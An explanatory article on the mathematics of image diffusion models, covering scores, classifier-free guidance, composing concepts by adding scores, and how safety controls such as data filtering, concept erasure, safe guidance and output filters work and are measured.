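# Adding and subtracting scores to make image diffusion models safer

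## What a diffusion model learns and where safety controls can act

An image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image over many small steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used models that generate images from written descriptions, both work this way. At each step, the network computes a direction in which to change the unfinished image. These directions are vectors, so developers can add them, subtract them and multiply them by a number. Developers use this arithmetic to make an image match its description more closely and to combine several descriptions in one image. Safety researchers use subtraction to steer images away from unwanted content. For example, subtracting the direction that leads towards nudity pushes an image away from it, and the same subtraction can supply the training target for a model that should stop drawing nudity altogether.

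### Adding noise and taking it away

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models in 2015. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed that these models could produce high-quality images. Their method has a fixed part and a learned part.

The fixed half is the forward process. It takes a training image $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise, which means an independent random number from a bell curve for every pixel value. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, a number that rises in a straight line from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. A sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, so nobody has to run the steps one by one. A single formula gives the image at any step $t$:

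$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise of variance one, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta$ for all steps up to $t$. With these settings, the factor in front of the image falls from almost 1 to about 0.006, so the image after the last step is effectively pure noise.

The learned half is a network that estimates the noise. During training, a program picks an image, a step and a sample of noise at random, mixes the image and noise using the formula above, and feeds the mixture and the step number to the network. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, and the true noise. Ho and colleagues also tried predicting the clean image directly, which gave worse pictures early in their experiments.

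Generation runs the steps backwards, and this is the reverse process. The program starts from pure noise. At each step it subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\hat\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad k_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the noise prediction at step $t$, $k_t$ sets how much of it to subtract, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise. The early steps determine the picture's overall structure and the later ones fill in detail, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a book on the theory. A control that starts late can therefore change less of the picture.

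### The score

The noise prediction has a second meaning, and the arithmetic rests on it. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability density of images after noising to step $t$. It is high where noised images are common and low where they are rare. The score is the gradient of its logarithm:

$$s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

The score is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, that together give the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, so it points towards more probable images. The definition uses noised images because clean photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, and their density may have no usable gradient. Adding noise spreads them out until every point has a score.

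Suppose, for a simple case, that an "image" is a single number and that the data follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The log-density is $-(x-\mu)^2/2\tau^2$ plus a constant, and its derivative is

$$s(x) = \frac{\mu - x}{\tau^2}$$

Plotted against $x$, this score is a straight line that slopes downwards and crosses zero at the mean. It is positive below the mean and negative above it, so it always points towards the mean, and its size grows with the distance. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ widens the bell curve and makes the line less steep, so the score becomes $(\mu-x)/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$.

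If the clean values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 4$, then the score at a noised value of 15 is $(5-15)/(9+16) = -0.4$. Adding $\sigma^2$ times the score to the noised value gives the best estimate of the clean value, $15 - 16 \times 0.4 = 8.6$. Statisticians call this rule Tweedie's formula. The remaining 6.4 is the estimated noise. Dividing it by $\sigma$ gives 1.6, which is $-4$ times the score.

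The same relation holds for any distribution of images. Write a noised image as $\tilde x = x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$. For one known clean image $x_0$, the noised versions form a Gaussian around it, and the score of that Gaussian is $(x_0 - \tilde x)/\sigma^2$, or $-\epsilon/\sigma$. The score of all noised images together is the average of these individual scores over the clean images that could lie behind $\tilde x$. An average is also what the network learns, because the average is the guess with the smallest squared error. It follows that

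$$s_t(x) = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\epsilon_\theta(x,t)$$

with $\sigma = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ in the notation of Ho and colleagues. The noise prediction points out into the noise and the score points back. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, reach this result from the training side: the loss for predicting noise is, up to a constant, the loss that statisticians already used for fitting a score.

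The equality is exact only for a perfectly trained network. Lai and colleagues point out that score estimates can be inaccurate where training samples are sparse. This is a concern for any method that pushes pictures away from the most common training examples.

The sampling step, written in terms of the score, is $(x_t + \beta_t\,s_t(x_t))/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ plus fresh noise. The score term moves the sample slightly toward higher log-density. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, treated the steps as a continuous process and showed that its reversal depends on the data only through the score. Changing the score during sampling therefore changes the generated images without any retraining.

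Scores are also much easier to combine than probabilities. A density must integrate to one over all possible images, and nobody can compute the constant that ensures this in so many dimensions. Taking the gradient of the log density to get the score removes this constant. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, adding two scores at the same noise level gives the score of the product of the two densities, and subtracting one from the other gives the score of their quotient.

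### How a prompt reaches the picture

The network described so far generates any probable image. To follow a prompt, it also needs the text as input. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder comes from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. The vectors enter the image network through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query from each location in the image and a key and a value from each piece of text, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. The layer then adds to each location a mixture of the values, weighted by how well that location's query matches each key.

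The network outputs a noise prediction conditioned on the prompt $c$, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. Given an empty prompt, the same network outputs the unconditional prediction. Most systems use both in classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect by extrapolating from the unconditional prediction past the conditional one.

The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention, but the cross-attention layers do not hold everything the model has learned about a concept. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar pictures of cars, using the word "car" in only one of the prompts. Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word, but self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed features of a car in both cases. An edit confined to cross-attention can therefore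 leave much of a concept in place.

Stable Diffusion is also a latent model, which means that it adds and removes noise on a compressed version of the image instead of on pixels. An encoder compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the denoised latent back into pixels. Rombach and colleagues proposed this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to reduce the compute needed for training, since training a powerful model on pixels often took hundreds of GPU-days. The definition of the score stays the same, with the latent in place of the image.

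*Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that many leading generators have moved to flow matching. A flow-matching model learns a velocity $v$, the direction and speed at which a point travels along a path between noise and image. The score can be computed from the velocity by a fixed formula. On the straight path $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, the noise prediction is $x_t + (1-t)\,v$, and dividing it by $-t$ gives the score.

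FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also differ from the older design by joining text and image into one sequence and applying attention to all of it, as *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes. Safety edits written for separate cross-attention layers therefore cannot be used on these models unchanged.

### Where a control can act, and who can remove it

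A developer can intervene in the training data, in the weights, in the sampling steps, in the prompt or in the finished image.

Filtering the training data is the earliest safety control and the most expensive. The best-known case is Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its makers trained it for 150,000 GPU-hours on a version of LAION, a collection of five billion images, from which they had removed explicit pictures. Gandikota and colleagues compared it with version 1.4 on I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the older model and 417 from the newer one, a drop of nearly half. Users reported that picture quality may also have suffered. It is hard to tell how much of these changes the filter caused, because retraining is so expensive that hardly anyone can repeat it with only the filter changed.

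Changing the weights after training takes far less computation. The concept erasure method of Gandikota and colleagues needs 1,000 training updates, each on one example. Safe guidance leaves the weights alone and adds a term to the score during sampling that pushes the picture away from unsafe content. A service can also refuse a prompt or rewrite it before the model receives it. After the picture is finished, a classifier can inspect it and block it. The first public release of Stable Diffusion included a simple filter of this kind.

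How useful these controls are depends on what the person they are meant to stop can access. Someone using a hosted service sends a prompt and receives a picture. They can only vary the input, because the model and all the code around it run on the provider's computers.

Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home can leave out the prompt check, the safety term in the sampling steps and the output filter, because these are in code separate from the network. That is why the filter in the first Stable Diffusion was so easy to disable. Data filtering and weight edits remain in effect because they shaped the weights themselves. For this reason, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

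Someone who trains the model further has even more power, because they can change the weights and introduce new images of the missing concept. A model's resistance to someone who only runs it is therefore no evidence that it would resist retraining.

### Harms and measures

Researchers test these controls mainly against sexual imagery, violence, the imitation of named artists and the copying of training images. The last two are easy to confuse. Gandikota and colleagues studied five modern artists and art series that Stable Diffusion reportedly imitates, and saw no direct copies, though the model had clearly learned their styles. Unlike a copy, which can be traced to one training image, a style comes from a large and unknown set of them. A search for near-duplicates finds copies, but to detect imitated style the researchers asked people to judge the pictures.

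A control can also do damage, by making ordinary pictures worse. The usual measure of that damage is FID, the Fréchet inception distance. A standard image classifier converts every picture into a list of features. The tester computes the mean $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of these features, once for real pictures and once for generated ones, and then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

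where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. Ho and colleagues brought FID on a standard set of small images down from 13.51 to 3.17 merely by changing how the training loss weighs the steps. The 3.17 comes from a comparison with the training images. Against held-out test images the same model scored 5.24, so FID values from different papers are comparable only if the reference pictures match.

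The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its text. CLIP converts both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. A safety control should leave the score unchanged on harmless prompts and lower it on prompts for an erased concept. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) notes that models like CLIP handle negation poorly, so the score is unreliable for prompts that name something to leave out.

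Two further measures concern the harm itself. The detector rate is the share of generated pictures in which an automatic detector finds the forbidden content; the I2P figures of 796 and 417 are raw counts from which such a rate is calculated. The detector's mistakes affect the rate, and a stricter detection threshold lowers it even when the pictures are the same. The attack success rate is the share of hostile test prompts, written or optimised to defeat the control, that still produce the content. A model can have a low detector rate on ordinary prompts and a high attack success rate. The attack success rate also depends on the tester's access and the number of attempts per prompt, so a test through a hosted service is weak evidence of what someone with the weights could obtain.

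## Guidance: strengthening a prompt by adding scores

An image model that samples from its conditional prediction alone tends to produce incoherent pictures that match the prompt poorly. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) observe in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that this happens even in large models, for reasons that remain unclear. The usual remedy is guidance, which changes the score during sampling to make the image match the prompt more closely. Safe guidance is the same operation with the sign reversed, so any gap between the intended and actual effects of guidance also affects safety controls.

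### Guidance with a classifier

Bayes' rule links the probability of an image given a condition to the probability of the condition given the image. For noised images at step $t$ and a condition $c$, such as the label "corgi", it reads

$$p_t(x\mid c) = \frac{p_t(x)\,p_t(c\mid x)}{p(c)}$$

Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes $p(c)$, which does not depend on the image, and leaves a sum:

$$s_t(x\mid c) = s_t(x) + \nabla_x \log p_t(c\mid x)$$

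The left side is the conditional score, which a sampler needs to draw corgis. On the right, $s_t(x)$ comes from an unconditional diffusion model, and the other term is the gradient of a classifier. Changing the pixels in the direction of this gradient increases the probability that the classifier assigns to "corgi".

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, applied this rule to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained the classifier on noised images, since it has to judge unfinished pictures, and multiplied its gradient by a guidance scale $w$. The noise prediction then becomes

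$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - w\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p(c\mid x_t)$$

At $w=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and it did not work. The classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of about 50% of belonging to the requested class, but Dhariwal and Nichol could see that the pictures did not show that class. The FID of their unconditional model worsened from 26.21 without guidance to 33.03. At $w=10$ the classifier's probability approached 100%, the pictures showed the right class, and FID improved to 12.00.

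Guidance can go wrong partly because it uses the classifier's slope rather than its output. A classifier's probabilities can be almost correct everywhere and still contain small, rapid ripples whose slopes point in the wrong direction. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) found in experiments that classifiers of similar accuracy produced guidance with very different errors, and the paper's guarantee holds only for sufficiently smooth classifiers. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that different classifiers sent samples along entirely different paths. A nudity detector that performs well on a test set may therefore still steer a diffusion model badly.

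### Guidance without a classifier

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) wanted to remove the classifier. It had to be trained separately on noised images, and following its gradient resembled an adversarial attack, in which someone adjusts an image until a classifier outputs the desired label. FID and similar measures also rely on an image classifier, so good results might have come from fooling classifiers rather than from better images.

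Their solution follows from Bayes' rule, rearranged. The classifier's gradient equals the conditional score minus the unconditional score, and a diffusion model can supply both. Substituting the difference gives classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde s_t(x) = s_t(x) + w\,\bigl[s_t(x\mid c) - s_t(x)\bigr]$$

The same formula holds for noise predictions. At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect. A scale of 1 gives the conditional prediction, and a larger scale extrapolates past it. If the unconditional prediction for one pixel value is 0.2 and the conditional prediction is 0.5, a scale of 3 gives $0.2 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.1$. Ho and Salimans, like several later papers, use a scale of 0 for the conditional prediction, so their numbers are lower by one. All classifier-free scales below follow the formula above.

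Ho and Salimans trained one network to make both predictions by randomly replacing the label with an empty one during training. Replacing it in 10% or 20% of the examples worked about equally well, and 50% was worse. The drawback is that the network has to run twice per step during sampling.

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) suggests why this method produces better pictures than a separate classifier. A classifier can ignore most of an image as long as it predicts the label, whereas a conditional density has to account for the whole image. Ho and Salimans pointed out that the two learned predictions are unconstrained lists of numbers, so their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. The derivation's link to a probability is therefore only approximate from the start.

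Guidance spread quickly because of its early gains. Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by adding the classifier's gradient to a model that already took the label as input. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, a classifier scale of 1 lowered FID from 10.94 to 4.59, but it also lowered recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, from 0.63 to 0.52. At a scale of 10, recall fell to 0.32 and FID rose back to 9.11.

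Ho and Salimans found the same trade-off at 128 by 128 pixels. FID was 7.27 without guidance, 2.43 at a scale of 1.3 and 21.53 at a scale of 5. The Inception score, which is high when a standard classifier confidently recognises the pictures, rose from 82 to 158 to 421. At the largest scale, the pictures were easiest to recognise, but their distribution was furthest from that of real photographs. Strongly guided samples also had saturated colours. Guidance at a scale of 1.5 improved the FID of a later model, DiT-XL/2, from 9.62 to 2.27, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*.

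### Why guidance misses the tilted distribution

The usual justification for scales above 1 starts from a property of logarithms. Multiplying the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x)$ by $w$ is the same as taking the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x)^w$. Guidance therefore seems to sample from

$$p^{(w)}(x) \propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{w}$$

The tilted distribution is the data distribution reweighted by the probability that an image meets the condition, raised to a power called the guidance scale. For example, two images might be equally common in the data but have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of meeting the condition. In the tilted distribution, the first is 3 times as likely as the second at a scale of 1, and 27 times as likely at a scale of 3.

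Guidance does not sample from this distribution. To sample from a target distribution, a diffusion sampler needs, at every step, the score of that target with noise added. Getting that score would require tilting the distribution of clean data first and then adding noise. Guidance instead tilts the distribution of data that already contains noise, and the order of these two operations changes the result.

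Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, write out the difference. Many clean images $x_0$ could lie behind one noised image $x_t$. Up to a constant, the two procedures multiply the density of $x_t$ by these factors:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(c\mid x_0)^{w}\,\big|\,x_t\bigr]}_{\text{tilt, then add noise}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(c\mid x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\bigr]\Bigr)^{w}}_{\text{add noise, then tilt}}$$

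Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible clean images. Suppose two clean images are equally likely, and one certainly meets the condition while the other certainly does not. At a scale of 3, the average of the powers is $\tfrac12(1^3+0^3)=\tfrac12$, but the power of the average is $(\tfrac12)^3=\tfrac18$. Guidance therefore gives this ambiguous noised image a factor that is a quarter of the correct one. The two factors agree at a scale of 1, and also when there is no noise, because only one clean image is then possible.

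Bradley and Nakkiran worked out a case where every distribution has an exact formula. Each "image" is again a single number. Unconditional images follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and conditional images follow one with mean 0 and variance 1. The tilted distribution is then a Gaussian with variance $2/(w+1)$, which is 0.5 when the scale $w$ is 3.

Adding noise of variance 2 widens the tilted distribution to a variance of 2.5, so its true score is $-x/2.5 = -0.4x$. At this noise level, the unconditional score is $-x/4$ and the conditional score is $-x/3$. Guidance combines them into $-x/4 + 3\,(-x/3 + x/4) = -0.5x$, which pulls towards the centre 25% more strongly than the true score.

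This error accumulates over the sampling steps, and its size depends on the sampler. The sampler described earlier adds fresh noise at each step. A deterministic sampler follows the score without fresh noise. Both produce the same distribution when there is no guidance, but with guidance the formulas of Bradley and Nakkiran give different variances:

| Guidance scale | Tilted distribution | Guided, with fresh noise | Guided, deterministic |
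|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 6.25 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

*Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale in the last row as recommended for a model in the FLUX.2 family. At that scale, the deterministic sampler produces samples with about a tenth of the tilted distribution's variance. The example proves that the usual justification is wrong, but it doesn't measure how wrong it is for a real model, because real images are not Gaussian.

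### Samples at the edge of the data

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler example. The data fill two separate squares, one for each class, with every point in a square equally likely. A point in the right-hand square belongs to the right-hand class with probability 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the tilted distribution covers that square evenly at every positive scale. But as the scale rose, the guided samples gathered at the edge of the square furthest from the other class.

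This happens because guidance adds a push proportional to $w-1$ and to the probability that the noised image belongs to the wrong class. In heavy noise the two classes overlap, so that probability stays above zero even for points well to the right. A large guidance scale magnifies the push and drives samples past their own class. Once they are so far out that the wrong class is practically impossible, the push fades and the ordinary conditional score draws them back. They reach the outer edge of the square too late to spread across it.

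Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, for two separate intervals on a line, the share of samples ending near the outer edge approaches 100% as the scale grows, even if the scores are exact. They found the same swing out and back in a model trained on handwritten digits, where a scale of 4 gave the best-looking results among the scales they tried. They did not see this pattern in their ImageNet test, where the classes are less neatly separated.

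The swing becomes dangerous when the scores contain errors, as learned scores always do. Another theorem in the same paper shows that for any level of average score error, however small, there are data distributions and score estimates within that error for which a large enough scale sends nearly all samples outside the data.

The proof builds an example with data on the intervals from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1. The estimated scores are exact up to a distant point and wrong beyond it. Noised data almost never reach that point, so the average error is tiny. Guided samples do reach it, because they swing outwards, and the false scores cancel so that the samples stop there and never return. The constants are far from practical, since the stopping point lies outside the data only at scales above roughly $10^{27}$. The theorem shows that a small average error cannot guarantee good behaviour at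 every scale, but it does not estimate the scale at which a real model would fail.

The mechanism still matters at ordinary guidance scales, because score estimates can be inaccurate where training images are sparse. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how to train the network to stay accurate at the points that tilted sampling visits. Without such training, a strongly guided sampler can depend on predictions that nobody has checked.

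### Guidance as denoising and sharpening

Bradley and Nakkiran partly explain what guidance does instead of sampling from the tilted distribution. For the sampler with fresh noise, they show that each guided step is equivalent to two simpler steps, provided the steps are very small.

The predictor removes a little noise using the ordinary conditional score, without guidance. The corrector then moves the sample towards a tilted version of the noised distribution at the new noise level. It uses Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step along a score and adds noise. With enough repetitions, this method samples from the distribution that the score belongs to.

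The exponent of the tilt in the corrector is not the guidance scale. The predictor contributes half a unit of the conditional score, and the corrector contributes half a unit of the tilted score with some exponent $w'$. Together they must equal one unit of the guided score:

$$\tfrac12\,s_t(x\mid c) + \tfrac12\bigl[(1-w')\,s_t(x) + w'\,s_t(x\mid c)\bigr] = (1-w)\,s_t(x) + w\,s_t(x\mid c)$$

Matching the terms gives $w' = 2w-1$. A sampler with a guidance scale of 3 therefore corrects towards a distribution with an exponent of 5. It never fully reaches that distribution, because it takes only one corrector step before the noise level changes.

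In tests with Stable Diffusion XL, extra corrector steps tended to improve image quality, and a larger guidance scale the match with the prompt. The account does not cover deterministic samplers, which are more common in practice. Bradley and Nakkiran also do not explain why deterministic and stochastic samplers produce similar pictures when their theoretical distributions can differ so much.

Other researchers have tried to bring guided samples closer to the tilted distribution. Moufad, Janati and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, start from a sample made with little or no guidance, then repeatedly add noise to it and remove the noise with guidance. Chen, Xu and Bu instead adjust the scale from step to step. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) derives the output of the deterministic sampler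 for the same purpose. An exact correction exists in theory, but *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* notes that nobody can compute it directly, so a developer would have to train an extra network to estimate it, which takes a lot of compute.

### Many dimensions and real models

Most of these examples have one or two dimensions, while an image has many thousands. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that the problem shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. They studied two Gaussian classes and drew 10,000 samples at each setting. In 2 dimensions, a scale of 16 pushed the samples well past the centre of their class and squeezed them together, but it had practically no such effect in 200 dimensions.

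The explanation again depends on the probability of the wrong class. The unconditional score is an average of the class scores, weighted by how likely each class is given the current noised image. In many dimensions, a sample's class is determined abruptly, while the sample is still very noisy. From then on, the average equals the score of that class, so the difference between the two scores is zero and guidance has no effect. All the detail forms after this point, so guidance does not change it.

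The result assumes exact scores and classes whose separation grows with the number of dimensions. Prompts seldom separate images this cleanly. For example, pictures that fit "a dog" overlap heavily with pictures that fit "a golden retriever". Pavasovic and colleagues also calculate how much overshoot and loss of variance remain when the number of dimensions is finite.

Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, study any number of Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions. They prove that if a class lies on the outside of the whole data distribution, a guided sample of that class always lands further out than an unguided one started from the same noise. Guidance also moves samples towards less probable images in a region next to the class, and this region grows with the scale. The two papers are consistent, since Jin and colleagues prove the direction of the shift and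 Pavasovic and colleagues show that its size can become negligible.

Measurements on a real model support the view that the shift matters. Jin and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 100 captions and found that the latents grew longer as the scale rose. Longer latents decoded into more saturated and often distorted pictures. They propose instead rotating the model's estimate of the clean latent towards the prompt and limiting how much the estimate's length can change.

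Metzer and colleagues tested newer models and gave the scale a more exact interpretation. They measure the benefit of guidance as the average rise in $\log p(c\mid x)$, and compare it with the divergence from ordinary conditional sampling, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. At any single noise level, the tilted version of the noised distribution gives the largest benefit for a given divergence. For these tilted distributions, each further unit of benefit adds $w-1$ units of divergence, which increases with the scale $w$.

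That interpretation applies to the ideal curve, and real samplers fall short of it. For the ImageNet class "zebra", the guided sampler of DiT-XL/2 distorted the pictures more than the ideal at every scale tested. The amount of distortion also varied between conditions. Goldfish became more recognisable with little distortion, while coral reefs became only slightly more recognisable until the pictures were heavily distorted.

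### What the scale means for a safety control

If guidance sampled from the tilted distribution, a provider could calculate the scale needed for a given level of safety. Suppose that 90% of a model's pictures each have a 0.9 probability of counting as safe, and the other 10%, the risky ones, each have a probability of 0.1. Tilting towards "safe" at a scale of $w$ would divide the odds of a risky picture by $9^w$. The share of risky pictures would fall from 10% to about 1.2% at a scale of 1, and to about 0.14% at a scale of 2.

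No such calculation is valid for the samplers in use. The guidance scale has no guaranteed meaning as a probability, and doubling it does not reduce unwanted pictures by any known factor. Its effect can change with the sampler, as the Gaussian example shows, and it changes with the prompt. Metzer and colleagues found that at a scale of 6.25, FLUX.2 drew corgis in space in a single pose, on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Its pictures of houses still showed different buildings and framing at a scale of 13.

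A very high guidance setting also has risks. It reduces variety, which Ho and Salimans warned could harm groups that are already rare in the training data, and it can move samples into regions where the network's predictions are unreliable. To measure how often a guided model produces forbidden content, a provider has to generate images and count the forbidden ones, then repeat the test after changing the model or the sampler.

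## Composition: combining concepts by adding their scores

Composition combines the scores of several concepts or models to sample from a new distribution. Guidance, which steers a picture towards one condition, is the simplest case, a product of an image model and a classifier. Developers use composition to put several described objects into one picture. Researchers have also based two safety proposals on it, one for image models from which a provider can withdraw training data and one for models with a mathematical limit on how often they copy a protected work.

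### "And" and "or"

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two distributions of images, for example pictures of dogs and pictures that contain a red hat. Their product stands for "and", and their mixture stands for "or":

$$p_{\text{and}}(x) = \frac{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}{Z} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{or}}(x) = \tfrac12\,p_1(x) + \tfrac12\,p_2(x)$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the product integrate to one. An image is probable under the product only if it is reasonably probable under both distributions, whereas under the mixture one of them is enough.

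As explained earlier, the score of the product is the sum of the two scores. The score of the mixture is a weighted average:

$$\nabla_x \log p_{\text{or}}(x) = r_1(x)\,s_1(x) + r_2(x)\,s_2(x), \qquad r_i(x) = \frac{p_i(x)}{p_1(x)+p_2(x)}$$

The weight $r_1$ is the probability that the image $x$ came from the first distribution. For example, if two Gaussians have variance 1 and means of −1 and 1, then at $x=1$ the first score is −2 and the second is 0. That point is 7.4 times as likely under the second Gaussian, so the weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. The mixture's score is therefore −0.24, whereas a plain average of the two scores would be −1.

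These weights can't be computed from the two scores alone, because a score describes how steeply the log-density rises at a point, while the weights depend on how high each density is there. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary diffusion models support products but not mixtures. To form mixtures, they trained networks that output the log-density itself, up to an unknown constant, and assumed that this constant was the same for both models.

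### From products of experts to composable diffusion

Researchers combined models by multiplying their probability distributions before diffusion models existed. In 2002, Geoffrey Hinton published a way to train "products of experts", in which each expert is a simple model of one feature of the data and their product is more capable than any of them alone. *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models* (Du, Li and Mordatch, 2020) applied the idea to images. An energy-based model outputs a single number for each image, the energy $E(x)$, and its density is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so adding energies multiplies densities. The paper combined a distribution of smiling faces with one of male faces to generate smiling male faces. It also included versions of "or" and "not" for combining concepts.

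Energy-based models were unstable to train and hard to scale up. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, moved the idea to diffusion models, using the noise prediction in place of the energy's gradient. They assume that the concepts $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are independent of one another once the image is known. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n) \propto p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x\mid c_i)}{p(x)}$$

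and the matching noise prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_i) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr]$$

With one concept, this is classifier-free guidance. With several, the network runs once for each concept and once with no concept, and each concept has its own scale $w_i$. Liu and colleagues tried this on GLIDE, an early text-to-image model from OpenAI, by splitting a long description into a pink sky, a sailboat and overwater bungalows. Images made from the combined scores showed the bungalows more accurately than images made from the single long prompt.

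They measured the effect on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. Each training image showed one to five objects, but its label gave the position of only one. In the test, the models had to generate objects at one, two or three positions at once, and a separate classifier checked 5,000 images per setting. A second test used relations, such as one object being to the left of another.

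| Share of images with everything requested | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, composable diffusion | 86.4% | 59.2% | 31.4% |
| Positions, energy-based models | 70.5% | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| Relations, composable diffusion | 60.4% | 21.8% | 2.8% |
| Relations, energy-based models | 78.1% | 24.2% | 4.3% |

Composable diffusion was more accurate at positions but less accurate at relations, by almost 18 percentage points for a single relation and by much less for two or three. Its pictures looked more realistic in both tests. Its accuracy also fell faster than chance would explain as concepts were added. If each position succeeded independently 86.4% of the time, three would succeed together 65% of the time. The measured rate was about half that, so the concepts must interfere with one another.

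Some failures were visible without a classifier, such as when a request for a bear in a red forest produced a red bear. Liu and colleagues also had little success combining models trained on different datasets.

### Why ordinary sampling misses the product

Part of the problem, as with guidance, is that adding the scores gives the score of the product of the noised distributions, while sampling requires the score of the product after noise is added to it. The two scores are the same only when no noise is left.

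The two Gaussians from above show how large the error can be. They have means −1 and 1 and both have variance 1, so their product is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ½. If we add noise at a level that keeps half of the signal variance, so that $x_t = \sqrt{0.5}\,x_0 + \sqrt{0.5}\,\epsilon$, the noised product has variance $0.5\times0.5+0.5=0.75$ and its score is $-x/0.75$, or about $-1.33x$.

Each of the original Gaussians keeps a variance of 1 at this noise level, while its mean shrinks to −0.71 or 0.71. The sum of their scores is

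$$-(x+0.71) - (x-0.71) = -2x$$

This is the score of a Gaussian with variance 0.5 instead of the correct 0.75, so it pulls towards the centre 50% too strongly. The summed score is $-2x$ at every noise level, which implies a constant variance of 0.5, but the variance of the correctly noised product rises from 0.5 without noise to almost 1 in pure noise.

This error carries over into the finished samples. In one small step with noise variance $\beta$, the sampler that adds fresh noise multiplies the sample by about $1-1.5\beta$ and adds variance $\beta$. These two effects balance when the variance is ⅓, instead of the correct ½. The deterministic sampler does much worse. It multiplies the sample by about $1-\beta/2$ at each step and adds no noise, so after the 1,000 steps of Ho and colleagues the spread is under 1% of its starting value. The samples all end up near the same point, even though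 both scores are exact.

### Repeating steps at the same noise level

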